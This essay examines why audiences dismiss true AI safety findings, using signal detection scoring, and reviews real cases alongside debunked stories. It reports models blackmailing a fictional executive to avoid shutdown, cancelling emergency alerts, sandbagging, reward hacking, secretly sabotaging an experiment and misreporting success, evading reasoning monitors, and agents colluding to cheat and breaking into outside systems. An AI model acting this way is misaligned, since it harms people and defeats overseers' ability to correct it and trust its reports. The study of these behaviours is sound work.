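# True AI safety findings that audiences dismiss as invented

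## What counts as a real finding, and how judgements are scored

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task on a computer by itself) used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI has confirmed that its models got into outside systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gave the counts after two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' transcripts.

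AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in ways their makers and users did not want, and how to prevent it. In much of this work, researchers place a model in a made-up situation, record what it does and publish the result. Some of these results, and some incidents outside the laboratory, sound like science fiction when someone retells them in a sentence. Laypeople, journalists and policymakers have to decide whether to believe these accounts, often without reading the source and sometimes when the accounts are mixed with invented ones. They can mistakenly dismiss a documented incident or believe a fabricated one.

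A true finding here is a published result or documented incident that occurred as its source describes, whatever it implies about future risk. For example, if a model threatens an executive in a simulated company, that is a true finding about a simulation, but a retelling that presents the executive as a real person is false. A foil is a false claim, matched in style and topic to true ones, that researchers show alongside them to test whether people can tell the difference.

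### Deception, sandbagging and reward hacking

Model deception is AI output that leads someone to a false belief in a way that serves the system's task or goal. A car dealer does the same thing when he invents another buyer to make a sale. A chatbot that gives last year's opening hours for a museum has made a mistake, but it has not deceived anyone in this sense, because the error serves no goal.

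Researchers define deception by AI in slightly different ways. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* counts "covert actions", defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information", so silence can qualify. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines "strategic deception" more narrowly, requiring both untrue information and a goal that differs from what the developers or deployers intended. A car dealer who keeps quiet about rust under a car would meet the first definition but not the second, so the choice of definition determines which cases researchers count. Apollo Research, the safety laboratory that ran the covert-action tests with OpenAI, reports a rate of 13% for OpenAI's o3 model before special training and 0.4% after it. These are true findings about covert actions in a set of test environments, but a headline saying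 "AI lies 13% of the time" would be false even though the number is correct.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by an AI system on a test of its abilities. In one experiment that Shaffer Shane and colleagues review, some models did worse when a high score would have made developers less likely to select them for deployment. A low score alone doesn't show that a model is sandbagging, because the model may be unable to do the task.

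Reward hacking is scoring well on a task's measure of success without achieving the task's purpose. A call-centre worker does the same thing by hanging up on difficult customers because the manager counts finished calls. Reward hacking is easy to confuse with sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, because both make a test score misleading, but sandbagging lowers the score below the model's real ability and reward hacking raises it above. An evaluator can find one without the other. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release check of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an automated review of the model's reasoning helped to show that sandbagging was unlikely, but also found many cases of cheating.

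The July 2026 incident was mostly reward hacking. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They tried to disguise their cheating from the scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Summarizing the episode as "AI agents conspired to fool their makers" would be partly wrong and would make it sound more dramatic than it was.

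### Four ways to dismiss a finding

"I don't believe it" can mean several things, and only some of them are mistakes about fact.

A person who calls a finding invented may mean that the event did not happen. If the finding is true, this is an error, and the record can correct it. The tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail have met this kind of doubt. One question-and-answer page is titled *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* The answer there is that nobody has debunked it, but that the behaviour appears only under very extreme conditions. That reservation is a separate objection, because it gives no reason to doubt that the test took place.

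Other people accept that a company published the result but suspect that it staged the result for publicity. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes the broader suspicion behind this one, which is that AI companies talk about danger to make their products look powerful, to distract from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to win regulation that shuts out smaller competitors. Alexander answers that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is a fair defence of the warnings' sincerity, but a sincere person can still publish a bad experiment, so outsiders need access to the records to judge any particular result.

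The Hugging Face case offers such access, within limits. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. However, OpenAI supplied those transcripts, and the agreed scope did not include checking the company's own report. The outside work makes it much harder to believe that the incident was staged, but it leaves some doubt about whether the account is complete. The factual error is believing that someone faked a result, which is different from suspecting a publicity motive. Companies often announce true things for gain, so even a proven publicity motive would not make a result false.

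The complaint that the test forced the behaviour is different, and it may be right. Fortune (2025) described the original blackmail test as highly engineered, saying Anthropic's researchers had left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this sort of artificiality among five weaknesses of laboratory work on scheming, their term for the covert pursuit of goals that developers or deployers did not intend. They add that an experiment may show a model's capability (what it can do when pushed) without showing its propensity (what it tends to do unprompted).

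To look for evidence on this objection, the same researchers collected more than 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X. They identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, including kinds of behaviour previously reported only from experiments. This is evidence against the claim that such behaviour happens only in contrived tests. The incidents don't show how often such behaviour occurs, because people post what alarms or amuses them. Artificial tests can also understate the problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

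Finally, a person may accept that something happened, even in ordinary use, and think that it matters little. Shaffer Shane and colleagues detected no catastrophic incident among their 698. They see the incidents they did find as precursors to something worse, but a reader can accept the same facts and be unconcerned. Public criticism often belongs to this family or the previous one. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, "irresponsible" is a judgement about how researchers designed and presented the study, and a person can agree with it without denying that the models wrote the threats.

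### Scoring belief and doubt

Psychologists usually use signal detection theory to measure how well people tell true claims from false ones. The theory assumes that true claims seem somewhat more plausible to a reader on average, but that some false claims seem more plausible than some true ones. The reader accepts any claim whose plausibility is above a certain threshold. The theory describes each reader with two numbers, one for how far apart true and false claims are in plausibility and one for where the threshold is.

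The calculation starts from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that the reader accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that the reader accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first, d-prime, measures discernment. It is 0 for someone who accepts true and false claims equally often, and it rises as they accept more true claims and fewer false ones. The second, c, measures response bias. It is positive for someone who leans towards doubt, negative for someone who leans towards belief, and 0 for someone who leans neither way.

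Suppose readers judge twenty claims about AI, ten true and ten false. Reader A accepts 6 true claims and 2 false ones, so H is 0.6 and F is 0.2. Their z values are 0.25 and −0.84, which gives a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about +0.29. Reader B accepts 8 true claims and 4 false ones, and Reader C accepts 6 of each.

| Reader | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
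| A | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 70% | 1.1 | +0.29 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 50% | 0 | −0.25 |

A and B are equally accurate and equally discerning, but A doubts more. A misses four true claims and believes two false ones, while B misses two true claims and believes four false ones. They are equally accurate only because half the claims are true. If 90 of 100 claims were true, a reader who judged like A would get 62 right and one who judged like B would get 78. If 90 were false, those scores would be reversed. Whether doubting more leads to more errors therefore depends on the mix of true and false claims a person meets, which is separate from how well that person judges them.

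The format is a familiar one. Scientific American's *How Susceptible Are You to Misinformation?* describes a standard test, built by the psychologist Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, with ten real and ten false headlines and a separate percentage for each kind. The percentage for real headlines is H, and the percentage for false ones is 1 − F. In a YouGov poll of 1,516 US adults the average person sorted about 65% of the headlines correctly, a figure that cannot by itself show whether the typical mistake was gullibility or doubt. Twenty items also make a coarse instrument for one person. If A had accepted a single further true claim, A's d' would have risen from 1.1 to almost 1.4. Maertens warned that someone with 18 right may in practice be as resilient as someone with 20. (A perfect score needs an adjustment as well, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1; researchers commonly add half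 a response to each count.)

A whole population can lean strongly towards one judgement. GovTech's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?* reports a YouGov survey in which Americans who were unsure about something online were six times more likely to assume it was fake than real. The survey didn't score accuracy, so it shows a habit but doesn't measure how well people tell real content from fake. Studies that score people's answers against the truth have sometimes found a bias towards scepticism too. *Generative AI Decreases Believability* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found a slight one for online news.

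#### Why true claims alone are not enough

A test that shows people only true AI safety findings and counts how many they reject cannot separate discernment (d') from bias (c). Readers A and C each accept 6 of the 10 true claims, so they would get the same score, even though A can tell true from false fairly well and is cautious, while C cannot tell them apart at all. B would score higher than A only because B is readier to say yes. Rearranging the two formulas gives z(H) = d'/2 − c. A test with no false claims measures only z(H), and any number of combinations of d' and c would produce the same value.

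Adding foils solves this only if readers can't identify them without judging the claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), an experiment on labels for AI-made images, showed participants true and false claims, each kind with both human-made and AI-made pictures. If every true claim had come with a human-made picture and every false one with an AI-made picture, participants could have scored well by reading the label and ignoring the claim. Similarly, if the true findings in a test of AI safety findings were strange and the foils ordinary, or the reverse, readers could sort them by strangeness alone. A sound test therefore needs both strange and ordinary examples of true findings and of foils.

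The wording of the question can distort the score too. Magda Osman of the University of Cambridge criticised one of Maertens's headlines, that Democrats support federal science spending more than Republicans do, because it could refer to voters or to members of Congress, and its truth depends on which. Questions about AI safety findings can have the same problem. Suppose reader B knows that the blackmail tests took place but thinks the set-up forced the outcome, and so marks two true items "false". B's hit rate drops from 0.8 to 0.6, d' falls from 1.1 to about 0.5, and the measured lean towards belief vanishes, although B has made no new factual mistake. A usable questionnaire would have separate questions about whether the event occurred as described and how the respondent interprets it.

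### Confidence and calibration

Discernment concerns which answers people give, while calibration concerns whether their confidence in those answers is warranted. Of the judgements that a well-calibrated person makes with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out right. The table gives invented figures for two readers who each make sixty judgements.

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right, calibrated reader | Right, overconfident reader |
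|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) |
| 80% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 13 (65%) |
| 95% | 20 | 19 (95%) | 15 (75%) |

Both readers report an average confidence of 78%, but the calibrated reader is right 78% of the time and the overconfident reader 65%. The overconfident reader's confidence therefore exceeds their accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the gap is widest when that reader feels most certain. This would matter to anyone communicating a risk, because a person who rejects a true finding with 95% confidence has little reason to look it up.

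Good calibration does not imply good judgement. If half the claims on a test are true, a reader who answers "50%" to every item is perfectly calibrated but shows no discernment. A reader could also sort nearly every claim correctly and still be poorly calibrated, for example by reporting only 60% confidence in each answer.

Measuring calibration requires many judgements and a clear scale. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged news items real or fake and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One participant rated an authentic story about voting in Kyrgyzstan "Fake 60", then changed this to "Real 100" after talking to a chatbot. The first answer was wrong, but it is not evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated person should be wrong on four in ten answers given at 60% confidence. Another participant rated an authentic story "Real 50",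 which could mean either an even chance of being right or a moderately strong feeling of confidence. Researchers cannot compare such ratings with accuracy unless they tell participants which meaning to use.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have shown laypeople, journalists or policymakers real and fabricated AI safety findings side by side and scored their answers, so there is no measured d', c or calibration curve for any of these audiences on this subject. The most similar studies each lack some part of this design.

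Research for *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, included a survey of 5,403 US adults that used invented names as foils. IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports that more than half of the men said they recognised two senior figures in AI who do not exist. Claiming to know a name is different, though, from believing that an event took place. Men and women differed much less in factual knowledge than in confidence and name recognition, a reminder that people can feel familiar with a field without knowing much about it.

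News Machines' *Presenting the Gen AI news quiz live on stage* describes a quiz held for fun with journalists at a festival in London. Each round hid one real use of AI in newsrooms among fakes written by the chatbot Claude. The organiser threw out the funniest fakes because they would have made the quiz too easy. Any researcher choosing foils must also decide which ones are too easy to spot, so d' always depends on both the reader and the particular set of false claims.

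A larger literature covers whether people can recognise AI-written text. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which blinded reviewers took 32% of ChatGPT-generated scientific abstracts for genuine ones. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. With "human-written" as the true category, those pooled rates give a d' of about 0.5 and almost no lean toward either answer, so the lecturers' experience of academic writing helped them little. But recognising who wrote a text is different from judging whether its claims are true, because a chatbot can accurately summarise a real incident and a person can invent one.

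The evidence on this question is therefore indirect. Psychological theory offers reasons why a true report might be hard to believe, but not a rate. Experiments in which people sort true news from false measure discernment and bias separately because they include both kinds of item, though they mostly cover politics and health. Prediction tests, in which people guess how real studies came out, show which results surprise them, but people can believe a result that surprises them. Opinion surveys record how dangerous people think AI is, which someone can get right or wrong without having heard of any finding. The most relevant evidence is how journalists and policymakers have received real cases, but those cases include only true findings, with no matched invented ones for comparison, so readers A and C can't be told apart.

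## Real results and the false stories that resemble them

### The blackmail tests

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a developer's report on a new model's tests and known risks. In one test, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that a newer AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, Anthropic told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

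The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said the newer system shared its values, and more often when they implied that the two systems' values differed. Given more freedom, it strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The researchers therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

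In June 2025 Anthropic followed this with a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an email agent at a fictional company. A new executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that afternoon. The researchers threatened to replace Alex, made the company's new direction conflict with a goal in Alex's system prompt (usually to serve American interests), or did both. In another scenario, the models could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival firm. Each percentage below comes from 100 runs.

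| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat alone | Leak: goal conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
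| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The rates depend on the set-up as much as on the model. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed the goal conflict, and Qwen3-235B almost never resorted to blackmail but leaked documents in three-quarters of its runs. When the researchers removed both pressures, no model blackmailed Kyle, and the only leak was in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. This control shows that the pressures caused the behaviour, and that finding a secret was not enough to make the models exploit it.

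A 96% blackmail rate means the model blackmailed in 96 of 100 runs of one script. It doesn't measure how often such a situation comes up, and Anthropic knew of no case in real use when it published the study. The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave, so the high rates for those two models were partly a result of that rewriting. The high rates for other companies' models are more informative because nobody had tuned the prompts to them. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

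The researchers also added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asking it to consider which before acting. In 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and it blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs. It stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time, and it blackmailed in 6.5% of those runs. This could mean that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour. The notice itself also seems to have reduced blackmail. These two groups of runs contain about 80 blackmail attempts, so even if every run in which the model gave no verdict had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been about 30%, far below the 86% and 96% in the table.

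In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was stuck in a server room with too little oxygen and lethal heat, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Seven of ten models cancelled it in more than half their runs, including Claude Opus 4 at 65% and DeepSeek-R1 at 94%. Anthropic called this scenario extremely contrived, and left out any model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts when it had no conflict with Kyle, because such a model might have misunderstood the task.

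A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic offered an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. They suggest that the model therefore treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it like the science fiction in its training text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI character had a name other than Claude. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although none of the stories were written about blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The claim that "Claude blackmails people in 96% of runs" was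 therefore true of one model and one script in 2025, not of Claude models in general.

Newer models have failed in other simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had twelve models work as research agents at a simulated AI laboratory, on an experiment the agent had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. In one of these, it planted a file of zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, reported success, and admitted the change only when the fictional project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, though most sometimes blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. With only 20 runs per model, a score of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers developed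 the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results can't be used to rank the models by honesty.

### Sandbagging

The evidence that models can sandbag is much stronger than the evidence that they do so unprompted. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes developer-induced sandbagging, which researchers create to study it, from model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from what the model has learned. Researchers may induce sandbagging by telling a model to do badly, or by training it to show a skill only after it receives a password. In its coverage of one study of models that researchers had trained to sandbag, The Decoder points out that such narrow training may produce a more superficial habit than a model would develop by itself.

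Detecting sandbagging is difficult even when researchers know it is there. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method from clinical psychology. On a two-choice test, a person with real memory loss should get about half the answers right by luck. A person who scores well below half must know the right answers and be avoiding them. When researchers told small language models to do badly, the models favoured particular answer positions, for example by choosing the same letter repeatedly, instead of avoiding the correct answer. A check that catches people faking memory loss could therefore miss sandbagging models.

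Apollo Research produced the best-known evidence of a model sandbagging without being told to fail. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave each model arithmetic questions and documents stating that the developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when the documents favoured a high score and 34% when they described this penalty. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 doing something similar to avoid losing capabilities it could use for a long-term goal.

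METR judged sandbagging unlikely in its own pre-release check of GPT-5, so "GPT-5 sandbags" and "GPT-5 did not appear to sandbag" both fairly summarize true findings. Apollo's scenario gave the model a reason to fail, while METR wanted to know whether its scores were too low. The Claude Opus 4 system card contains a similar pair. In a summary that Gruber (2025) quoted on his blog, Anthropic reports little evidence of sandbagging in any version it tested. The card also includes Apollo's finding that an early version could sandbag when it learned from its context that a high score would stop its deployment. A reader who had seen only one of these passages might well call an accurate report of the other false.

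The UK government's AI Security Institute also concluded that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but it had not yet seen evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of the institute's report. Whether Apollo's results count as spontaneous depends on the definition, because nobody told those models to fail, but researchers wrote the documents that gave them a reason to.

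Results from September 2026 concern GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI checks the model with monitors, which are automated systems that read its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that when testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI also found the model less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety tasks it disliked. Anyone who retold his worry as "OpenAI caught its newest model sandbagging" would be inventing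 a finding.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no sandbagging among their 698 incidents, which came from ordinary use. They attribute this to the concept, which applies only to tests. Their search therefore provides no evidence about how models behave when developers measure their abilities.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is much older than chatbots. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected dozens of cases. Most came from evolutionary algorithms, which make many copies of a program with random changes, keep the copies that score best, and repeat. One system had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The system produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in it was out of order. In another case, the test compared a program's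 output with a file of correct answers. An evolved program deleted the file and output nothing, so it got a perfect score.

One of the cases is closer to sandbagging. The biologist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to remove any that had evolved to copy themselves faster. He paused each new organism and measured its speed in a separate test environment. The population evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there, so the organisms passed the test and survived. Selection had kept whatever passed, which is enough to produce behaviour that sounds cunning, even though the programs had no wish to fool Ofria.

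Language models take similar shortcuts when they write software. For example, a model may write the expected answer directly into a program so that it passes a test without solving the problem. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, highlighted Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 did this 67% less on average than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 did it 69% less. These findings are also true, but they are good news and few people outside the field have heard of them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected more colourful cases from social media. In one, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then made up data to make the repair look successful. It said it had done this so that the user would stop being angry.

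### Three stories that went wrong

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to a summary on the society's website, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders. The story spread around the world in early June.

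The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the society added a correction to its page. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He was right about that, because the imaginary drone was reward hacking in the same way as the program that deleted the answer file.

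The Facebook story started with a real experiment. In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on chatbots that learned to bargain over books, hats and balls. When two bots practised on each other and both kept learning, their messages drifted away from normal English, because nothing in the scoring rewarded them for staying intelligible. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they stopped one bot from changing during practice. In July *Fast Company* printed some of the garbled dialogue, in which one bot kept repeating "to me". By the end of the month, other outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI in alarm after it invented a secret language.

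Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called this coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as pulling the plug on an AI. The paper had already described the language drift and the remedy, so anyone who read it could have corrected the story. It also contained a finding that fits the theme of dangerous AI much better. Some bots learned to feign interest in an item they did not value so that they could later concede it. The researchers had not programmed this tactic, and the viral story usually left it out.

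The TaskRabbit story is mostly true. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card that described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

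In many retellings, GPT-4 decides to hire a human and does so by itself. In June 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through the center's fuller account and pointed out how much a person had helped. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the steps on the website, because the model could not use a browser. OpenAI's short summary did not mention this help, so even someone who checked the system card could be misled. GPT-4 did lie to the worker, but it did not plan and carry out the hiring alone.

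### How much a contrived test can show

Given the corrections to these stories, it is reasonable to ask whether the drama in the real tests also came from the people who ran them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, presents the most detailed version of this criticism. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers reported striking anecdotes and credited the animals with something close to human language. Then Herbert Terrace, who had led one of the projects, studied videotapes of a chimpanzee called Nim and concluded that Nim was largely imitating his teachers' signs to get rewards.

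Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. Researchers rely on memorable examples, often without control conditions or a clear hypothesis, and by describing the output with words such as "pretends" and "wants", they assume what the study should be testing. If a prompt gives a model a goal, a threat and a secret, the model may only be completing the story the prompt set up.

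Anthropic concedes part of this. Its prompts placed all the important facts close together, and it acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the dramatist's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later. A model might use the affair simply because the text mentions it. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic later explained the behavior as the model continuing a dramatic story, which is closer to the critics' view.

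A contrived test can still show what a model will do under the conditions of the test. Car makers crash vehicles into concrete blocks, though few drivers ever hit one head-on, because the crash shows how the car behaves under stress. The 16-model study also had the kind of controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Models in the control condition read about the affair too, and none of them used it, so knowing the secret can't by itself explain the blackmail. Even if a model is only continuing a story, a threat it sends from a working email account can still harm the person who receives it.

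The comparison with cars fails in one respect, because a model may recognise a test and a car cannot. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it stated that it was being evaluated, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not follow this pattern. In the simulated laboratory, it secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. With so few runs, the two rates are indistinguishable, and nobody can assume that artificiality always distorts results in the same direction.

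The incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored highest happened in ordinary use. An AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained nothing designed to provoke the attack. Nobody had closed off the agent's other options, as Anthropic's researchers had for Claude. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that an agent can try to pressure a person without an experimenter arranging it.

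The objection is a strong reason not to treat a laboratory rate as a forecast, but it does little to refute the claim that models can behave this way.

### Vividness, named sources and exact numbers

A headline gives readers only a few clues to whether one of these claims is true. The table compares six such claims.

| Claim | Status | Vivid? | Named source | Exact rate | What a checker would find |
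|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone killed its operator in a simulation | False | Yes | An Air Force colonel | None | No experiment |
| Facebook shut down bots that invented a language | False | Yes | Facebook's laboratory | None | A paper that contradicts the story |
| GPT-4 decided by itself to hire a worker and lied to him | Partly false | Yes | OpenAI | None | A fuller account of the human help |
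| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in a simulation | True | Yes | Anthropic | 96 of 100 runs | The method and the code |
| An agent published an attack on a software volunteer | True | Yes | The volunteer | None | Blog posts and the agent's system prompt |
| Claude Opus 4 took fewer shortcuts in code than an older model | True | No | Anthropic | 67% fewer | A published system card |

Readers cannot tell the true claims from the false ones by how vivid they are. People repeat striking stories whether or not they are true, so nearly everything that reaches a wide audience is vivid. The dull item in the table is true, but someone could easily invent a dull false claim about small changes in a test score.

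A named source doesn't help readers tell the true claims from the false ones either. All six claims have one, and the drone story came from Hamilton, an official directly responsible for the subject, speaking at a conference run by a respected society. A name makes a correction possible, since reporters could go back and ask Hamilton, but the correction came after millions of people could have read the story.

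Exact rates are a somewhat better sign that a story is true, because none of the false versions gave a number of runs. But the matplotlib incident has no rate either, since it happened once, and anyone inventing a claim can add a percentage. Other precise details are even weaker evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Willison quoted an email from the published code for the server-room scenario. It gives the oxygen level as 15.4%, the temperature as 67°C and the time since Kyle's exposure began as 2 minutes 31 seconds. Anthropic's researchers made up all these figures for a fictional emergency.

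The last column separates the cases best. For each true claim, a checker can find a record of what someone did and how the system responded. The drone story never had a model, a date or a set of runs to look up. Records can still mislead, since a screenshot of a conversation can be forged, and OpenAI's summary of the TaskRabbit test was misleading by omission. They also help only people who look them up, which headline readers usually don't do.

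Knowing about past hoaxes can mislead even a careful reader. A 2023 story about an AI drone killing a person in a simulation for standing in the way of its goal was false. Two years later, Anthropic reported that most of the models it tested in the server-room scenario would cancel a rescue and let the executive die. Someone who remembered the correction to the drone story would have had a sensible reason to dismiss the new result, even though it was real.

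## Why a true report can be harder to believe than an invented one

It is reasonable to doubt a new story because it resembles a known hoax, but doing so can make a true report harder to believe than a false one.

### Hume's rule for extraordinary reports

In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked when a reasonable person should believe a witness who reports something extraordinary. He argued that people trust witnesses only because they have learned from experience that witnesses usually tell the truth. They have also learned which events are common and which are rare. When someone reports an event unlike anything the listener has seen, these two lessons conflict. The listener then has to decide which would be stranger, that the event happened or that the witness lied or made a mistake. Hume's advice was to "always reject the greater miracle", meaning the stranger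 of the two possibilities.

One of Hume's examples is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first people who told him about frost. Hume held that the prince "reasoned justly", even though he was wrong, because nothing in his experience resembled freezing water and he needed very strong testimony to accept it. Most people similarly have no experience of AI agents in safety tests.

Hume was mainly interested in miracles that violate the laws of nature, and many readers have taken him to mean that no testimony could establish one. Earman argues in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* that probability theory makes Hume's reasoning clearer but does not support so strong a conclusion. In any case, a language model that threatens an executive does not break any law of nature. Like the frost in Hume's example, it is only unfamiliar, so enough good evidence should persuade a reasonable doubter.

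### One surprising report in numbers

How much evidence is enough depends on how unlikely the event seemed beforehand and how easily the report could be false. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

Suppose an AI company reports that a model did something bizarre in a test. Before the report, the reader gave this a probability of 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. The reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the company is a reliable source, which would make the report with probability 0.95 if the event had happened and 0.01 if it had not. There is a 30% chance that the company is a promoter, which would make the report half the time whether or not the event had happened. All these figures are invented. They give

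P(report if true) = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.815

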